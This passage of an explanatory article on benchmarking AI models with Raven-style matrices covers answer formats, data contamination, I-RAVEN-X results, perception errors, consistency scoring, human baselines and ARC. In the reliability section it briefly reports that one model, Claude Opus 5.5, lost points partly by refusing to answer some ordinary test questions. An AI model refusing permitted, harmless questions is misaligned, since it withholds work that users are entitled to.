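Benny and colleagues' *single-choice* protocol gives the solver the matrix with one option at a time, rather than with all the options or none. The solver rates how well each option fits, and the highest-rated one becomes its answer. Because the solver never gets the options together, it can't pick the one that most resembles the rest. This is why CoPINet's score on RAVEN collapsed under this protocol.

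A language model can do something similar with probabilities. Webb and colleagues' digit matrices of 2023 were an early test of language models on Raven-style items written as numbers. GPT-3 matched or surpassed people both when it wrote the answer itself and when it chose from a set of options. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* uses the digit matrices to compare ways of reading an answer from a model. One is to show it the matrix and the options and ask it to choose. Another is to measure the *surprisal* of each option, which is low when the model considers the option a likely continuation of the matrix:

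surprisal = −log₂ P(option | matrix)

Suppose a model reads the matrix whose answer is (3,1,7). For the first number, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to 5, 0.25 to 3 and 0.05 to 7. It assigns 0.8 to each of the correct second and third numbers. The surprisal of (3,1,7) is then 2 + 0.32 + 0.32, or about 2.6 bits, and that of (7,1,7) is about 5.0 bits. If the answer set doesn't contain (5,1,7), the model gets the item right. If it has to construct the answer and writes the most likely number in each place, it writes (5,1,7) and gets the item wrong.

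With the same knowledge, a model can select the right answer but construct a wrong one, because the answer set doesn't include its mistake. This can happen without guessing or elimination, so judging options separately removes the clues that come from comparing them but doesn't turn a selection score into a construction score.

A stricter version would have the solver accept or reject each option instead of taking the one with the highest rating. If it accepts two, the test-maker can check whether both fit the matrix, so this format could help find ambiguous items. The share of correct judgements would be a misleading score, though, because a solver that rejected every option would be right about seven of the eight. A better score would be the share of items on which the solver accepts the key and rejects all the distractors.

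### Choosing a format

Having the solver construct an answer removes every clue in the answer set, but it also gives the solver less information about what the test-maker wants. With the rows (1,2,3), (1,2,3) and (2,3,?), a solver that first tries adding the first two numbers can drop that rule if 5 isn't among the options. If it has to construct the answer, it writes 5, and a checker that accepts only the progression's answer, 4, marks it wrong.

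Rival rules are a bigger problem for solvers that construct an answer than for those that select one. In the earlier calculation for progressions and sums, the two rules clashed in nine cases, and a balanced answer set contained the rival answer in only one of them. A solver that constructs its answer can give the rival answer in all nine.

NeuroCognition provides tentative evidence that models benefit from knowing which patterns to consider. When the prompt listed the possible kinds of rule, construction scores rose by an average of 4.7 points and selection scores by 2.5. The paper reports no significant effect in either format, but a paired *t*-test on its published construction scores gives a *p*-value of about 0.02. A list of rules narrows the possible readings much as answer options do, but without revealing anything about the particular answer.

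For a construction test, the checker should accept every panel that satisfies the intended rules, even if its irrelevant attributes vary. The test-maker should also check the matrices for rival rules, since there is no answer set to exclude the panels those rules would produce. If the solvers are language models, it helps to keep the answer short, as in the digit matrices, so that a failure to write it correctly isn't mistaken for a failure to find the rule.

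Selecting an answer is still easier to score than constructing one, and it suits matrices with several acceptable panels. It needs a balanced answer set and a context-blind test, which checks whether a solver can find the keyed answer without seeing the matrix. Even then, a solver may find that answer by rejecting those that break a rule, which takes some reasoning but does not require working out the whole panel. Whether this matters depends on what the puzzles are meant to measure.

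A test-maker can combine the formats by asking for a constructed answer first and then showing the options for the same matrix. If the solver constructs a panel that follows a rival rule, it can revise its answer when that panel isn't among the options. If it constructs nothing sensible and then selects the key, the test-maker knows that the options helped it find the answer. The constructed answer must come first because a solver that has seen the options can simply copy one.

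## Reading a model's score

A score of 80% on a matrix test means that the solver chose the test-maker's answer on four out of five items. The score alone doesn't show how well the solver reasons abstractly, because clues in the answer set can raise it and ambiguous items can keep even a perfect reasoner below 100%. Its meaning also depends on how the solver prepared, whether it had seen the items before, how accurately it reads the pictures, and how people score under the same conditions.

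### Practice on similar items

People usually see a practice item before they take Raven's test. Researchers train networks on tens of thousands of items from RAVEN, or more than a million from PGM, and then test them on items from the same generator. The scores therefore measure how well the networks have learned one generator's items. On PGM's harder splits, where the test items contain something absent from the training items, most of that success disappeared.

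In 2021, Mitchell argued more broadly that having a concept means being able to extend it to new situations, as people do when they go from a bridge over a river to "bridging the gender gap". AI systems of the time often struggled to use what they had learned outside their training. One of the puzzles Mitchell describes asks what pqrs changes to if abc changes to abd. Anyone who understands a progression in a matrix can answer pqrt, because both puzzles depend on the idea of "the next one". WReN, trained only on matrices, is an extreme case. It can't attempt the letter puzzle because it accepts only pictures of panels and returns only a score for each option.

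A person's matrix score is informative mainly because it correlates with their scores on other reasoning tests, but a network that can only solve matrices has no other abilities for its score to predict.

The objection applies less to general language models. GPT-3 solved Webb and colleagues' digit matrices without training aimed at such puzzles, and it could also attempt letter puzzles and many other tasks. Researchers can therefore check whether a general model that does well on matrices also does well on other tasks. But outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained, and a developer can always add puzzles to it.

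In *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?*, Sule, Ince and colleagues (2026) show how much such training can change a score. They trained two small open models on visual puzzles from four collections and tested them on 400 other puzzles from the same collections. The best mixture of training puzzles raised accuracy from 24.7% to 48.8%. They conclude that models can learn logical deduction, but the gain could also come from familiarity with these types of puzzle. They also found that right answers sometimes came with flawed reasoning, and that the original models often reasoned more consistently than the trained ones. Some of the trained models repeated the same text endlessly or returned nothing.

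### Items that are already online

A model's training data may also have included the test itself. Camposampiero and colleagues warn that I-RAVEN's test items and solutions are available online, where developers could have collected them for training.

If the items came from a generator, the test-maker can easily check for memorization by running it again with the same settings and comparing the model's scores on the old and new items. A clearly higher score on the old items suggests that the model memorized them. The new items follow the same rules, however, so a model trained on text about RAVEN can still start by trying the four rules that RAVEN uses.

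Camposampiero and colleagues built I-RAVEN-X to provide new and harder items. It extends I-RAVEN's simplest layout, with one figure per panel, and describes every panel in numbers. Each row has ten panels instead of three, and an attribute can take up to 1,000 values instead of ten. Constants and progressions run for longer, and a distribution of three values becomes a distribution of ten. In a sum, the tenth value is the total of the first nine, and in a difference, it is the first value minus the next eight.

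In one sample item, the last row begins (70,35,52), (93,34,52), (88,33,52) and ends (27,28,52), (6,27,52) before the gap. The second number falls by 1 at each step, so the next is 26, and the third stays at 52. The first numbers repeat those of the row above, shifted by one place, so the next is 7. The key is therefore (7,26,52). The answer set is balanced, with options that combine 7 or 83, 26 or 55, and 52 or 37.

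### Two groups of models, two different tests

Camposampiero and colleagues compared two older language models, Llama-3 70B and GPT-4, with two *reasoning models*, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In the table, "items" is the share of items each model got right, and "sums" is the same share for attributes that follow the arithmetic rule. The I-RAVEN-X columns are for attributes with 1,000 possible values.

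| Model | I-RAVEN, items | I-RAVEN, sums | I-RAVEN-X, items | I-RAVEN-X, sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0% | 45.0% | 74.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 93.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| o3-mini | 86.6% | 74.4% | 81.0% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% | 74.8% | 82.8% | 65.8% |

R1 scored slightly higher on the new items than on the published ones, so there is no sign that it relied on remembered answers. Camposampiero and colleagues also conclude from the sums that reasoning models are far better at long arithmetic than other models. The advantage is probably real, but the figures exaggerate it because the two groups of models seem to have taken different tests.

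The reasoning models chose from eight options. The older models apparently had to write the missing values themselves, since the worked examples for that method contained complete matrices and no options. Half the options in a balanced set have the right value for any given attribute, so a model picking at random gets 50% of the sums right, while a model that has to write a number between 0 and 999 gets almost none right by luck.

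The older models' own scores support this reading. The generator chooses evenly among four rules for size and colour, and never applies arithmetic to shape. The share of items with at least one sum is therefore 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, or 44%. Llama got almost every sum wrong, so it can have worked out the whole panel in at most about 56% of the items, yet it scored 74.2%. The extra points make sense if somebody matched its written values to the closest option. With one sum wrong, two options fit the other values equally well, and with two sums wrong, four do. A model that gets every sum wrong and everything else right would then average

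9/16 + (6/16 × 1/2) + (1/16 × 1/4) ≈ 76.6%

This is close to both older models' scores on I-RAVEN-X. A model can therefore solve three-quarters of these items without being able to add.

Correcting the reasoning models' sums for a 50% chance level changes the comparison:

| Model | Sums on I-RAVEN | Sums on I-RAVEN-X |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as published | 73.6% | 8.4% |
| o3-mini, corrected | 48.8% | 21.6% |
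| DeepSeek R1, corrected | 49.6% | 31.6% |

GPT-4 now leads on the short sums, while the reasoning models keep a smaller lead on the long ones. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's corrected score on the short sums rises to 72.2%, about level with GPT-4's. The comparison also favors GPT-4, because Camposampiero and colleagues asked it about each attribute separately, seven times each, and took the majority answer, but gave the reasoning models one prompt per item.

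### Adding noise

A model given an item as numbers doesn't have to recognise anything in an image, so Camposampiero and colleagues added two kinds of noise to simulate imperfect perception. They added up to ten random numbers to each panel as irrelevant attributes. They also blurred values by replacing a value with three neighbouring values and a probability for each. For example, 917 might become 916 with probability 0.21, 917 with 0.53 and 918 with 0.26.

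| Noise | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| Ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| Strongest blur | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| Both | 17.0% | 23.2% |

Each kind of noise alone lowered the models' scores by 5 to 20 points. Both kinds together lowered them by about 60 points, far more than the two separate drops combined, and brought both models close to the 12.5% expected by chance. The models got only 41% and 45% of the sums right, no better than random guessing. They must have made mistakes on the easy rules too, because a model that guessed on the sums but got everything else right would have scored 76.6%.

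A solver doesn't need to track several possible outcomes at once to answer Camposampiero and colleagues' items, although they conclude that reasoning models can't do this. The true value always has a probability above 0.5, so a solver can keep the most probable value in each group of three, discard the rest and recover the original item. In their sample item with irrelevant attributes, the answer set also reveals which attributes matter. Each of the three real attributes takes only two values across the eight options, while each of the ten random ones takes a different value in every option. The models evidently failed to find or carry out these simplifications, which is a different weakness from being unable to reason about probabilities.

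Part of o3-mini's drop may be due to the limit of 25,000 tokens on the models' reasoning. It used an average of 18,482 on the noisiest items, so it may often have run out. If a model gave no usable answer, the scoring program entered the first option, which would pull the score towards chance. R1 used only 7,147 tokens on average, so the limit is unlikely to explain its drop.

Both reasoning models date from January 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. More recent tests of other kinds give a better idea of what current models can do and where they still fail.

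### Perception against reasoning

A solver can infer every rule in a drawn item and still answer incorrectly because it misreads a panel. An item with eight context panels and eight options contains 16 pictures. A model that reads each picture correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, reads all 16 correctly in about 72% of items (0.98¹⁶). Some misreadings don't prevent a correct answer, though, as Xu and colleagues' solver showed.

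Current models still make many perceptual mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to misperceiving a picture, and a second AI judge put the figure at 72%. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). The exam contains no matrices, and its analogy category was dropped after quality checks, but matrix rules also use position and number.

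These percentages don't apply directly to matrix puzzles. More than half of the exam's questions include a picture, and a question was included only if some model had already failed it. Still, *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses in models across 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

Extra reasoning does little to improve a model's visual perception. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. So if a model's score on drawn matrices stays flat as its reasoning effort rises, poor perception is one likely cause.

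The most direct way to separate perception from reasoning is to give a model the same items as drawings and as numbers. The difference in scores shows how much the drawings lower its performance, although the numbers also remove the need to decide which features matter. Another way is to ask the model about the panels. Sule and colleagues describe MARVEL, a 2024 set of 770 puzzles, each paired with questions about what the picture shows. Models sometimes solved a puzzle but failed its perception questions, which suggests that they guessed or used a shortcut.

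### Right once or right every time

Kelly and colleagues also measured how reliably models succeed. They wrote the questions in groups of four that require the same skill, and gave every model six attempts at each question. If *c* of the six attempts are correct, the probability that four attempts drawn at random are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from *c*. A model that is right on five of six attempts has an ordinary score of 83%, but this stricter score is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a group gives the probability of getting all 16 answers right.

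The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and averaged 85.8% on this strictest measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra dropped from 97.8% to 92.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 91.2% to 63.0%, partly because it refused to answer some questions. Two models with similar single-attempt scores can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

A matrix test could use the same method, with four versions of each item that keep the rules but change the values and the order of the options. With eight options, a random guesser would pick the key in all four versions only once in 8⁴ = 4,096 tries, so lucky guesses would almost disappear. The order has to change because a solver that always chooses the first option would otherwise be perfectly consistent.

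However, ambiguous items lower a score more when scoring requires consistency. Suppose 10% of the items have two equally good answers and a perfect reasoner picks between them at random. It averages 95% on single attempts but gets all four attempts right on only 90% + 10%/16, or 90.6%, of the items.

### Comparing models with people

For a human baseline, papers on RAVEN usually need Zhang and colleagues' score of 84.4% for college students. This baseline is weak because the students had practised, saw only clearly visible items, and chose from RAVEN's original, flawed answer sets. Some of them may have noticed the shortcut, so their score doesn't necessarily apply to I-RAVEN, let alone to items written as numbers.

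PGM has no proper human baseline. Going by Barrett and colleagues' informal trials, "human level" could mean a score anywhere from near chance to above 80%, depending on how much practice people have had.

The human baseline for *Humanity's First Exam* is a better example to follow. Four people answered each original question independently, and nobody answered a question they had written or reviewed. They had pen and paper but no calculator, search engine or AI. A reviewer then checked whether each wrong answer came from the person's mistake or a flaw in the question. A matrix test needs the same check to find rival rules.

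The choice of questions affects the result. People got 80.3% of the answers right on the 315 candidate questions. Kelly and colleagues then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people had solved, along with others that failed a quality check. This raised the human score to 90.8% on the remaining 136 questions, although the people were no better at solving them. Each question also had to be one that some model had failed, so the exam can't show how people and models compare on easy questions in general.

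A model and a person can also get the same total score with different abilities. People answered 84% of the visual candidate questions correctly, their best result, and 76% of the mathematical ones, their worst. The models showed the reverse pattern on the final questions, with 98% on mathematics and 83% on vision. A model and a person who both score 80% on drawn matrices may fail on different items for different reasons.

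### Comparing matrices with ARC

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is the best-known test of abstract reasoning in AI that offers no answer options. François Chollet introduced it in 2019, drawing partly on Raven's matrices. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, usually three to five, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets a new first grid and has to produce the second one exactly, with no credit for a nearly correct grid. The tasks used for official scores are secret.

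ARC gives no answer options, so a solver can't eliminate wrong ones or use them as clues. Even a 3×3 grid with ten colours has a billion possible answers, so random guessing almost never succeeds. ARC can therefore give every solver two attempts while barely raising the chance of a lucky guess, and a solver that finds two plausible rules can submit an answer for each. On a matrix item with eight options, a second attempt would double the chance level to 25%.

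Scores on ARC have risen quickly. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, uses the same format but requires several rules at once or rules that depend on context. In the 2025 competition, where entries run offline on limited hardware, the winner scored 24.03%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that this year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the secret tasks and that three other teams also passed 85%. General models have improved too. Vahdati and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% by February 2026.

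These results are strong evidence that AI systems don't need answer options to find abstract rules, and they suggest that current systems would do well on matrices written as numbers. They are weaker evidence about drawn matrices, because ARC's grids are small and use few colours, which makes them easy to perceive.

A high ARC score also only partly answers Mitchell's concern. Teams build their entries specifically for this competition, and the 2025 winners trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial tasks. Faisal mentions a network with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, above the winning score from a year earlier. General models' results are stronger evidence of transfer if their developers didn't train them on similar tasks.

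The human baseline on ARC-AGI-2 depends on how it is defined. Panels of experts solve all the tasks, about 75% of the people who attempt a given task solve it, and the average test-taker scores 60%. A system that scores 70% is therefore above "human level" by the last figure and below it by the other two.

#### The model and its set-up

An ARC score often measures a whole system, not just a language model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. In that entry, several copies of an open model write and test programs that transform the grids, and another step checks and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to the combination of many design and training choices.

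The set-up matters even more in ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026 and consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the organisers' standard software and 100% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other compressed its history to save space.

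A matrix item involves no moves, so a solver doesn't need to remember earlier ones. But a limit on reasoning can cut an answer short, as may have happened with o3-mini. A solver that can run code can also test its rule on every panel before answering.

### What to report with a matrix score

A report of a matrix score should state:

- which generator or test the items come from, how many there are, and whether the solver saw drawings, numbers or text
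- whether the solver trained on similar items, and whether the test items were public before its training ended
- how many options each item had, how the test-maker wrote the distractors, and the context-blind score
- whether the solver saw the options before answering, and how its answer became a choice if it didn't
- how the test-maker looked for rival rules, and what happened to the ambiguous items
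- the exact model, its reasoning effort and token limit, any tools or repeated prompts, and how missing answers counted
- the score on single attempts, its margin of error, and the share of items the solver got right every time
- who the human test-takers were, how much they practised, and whether they answered the same items in the same format
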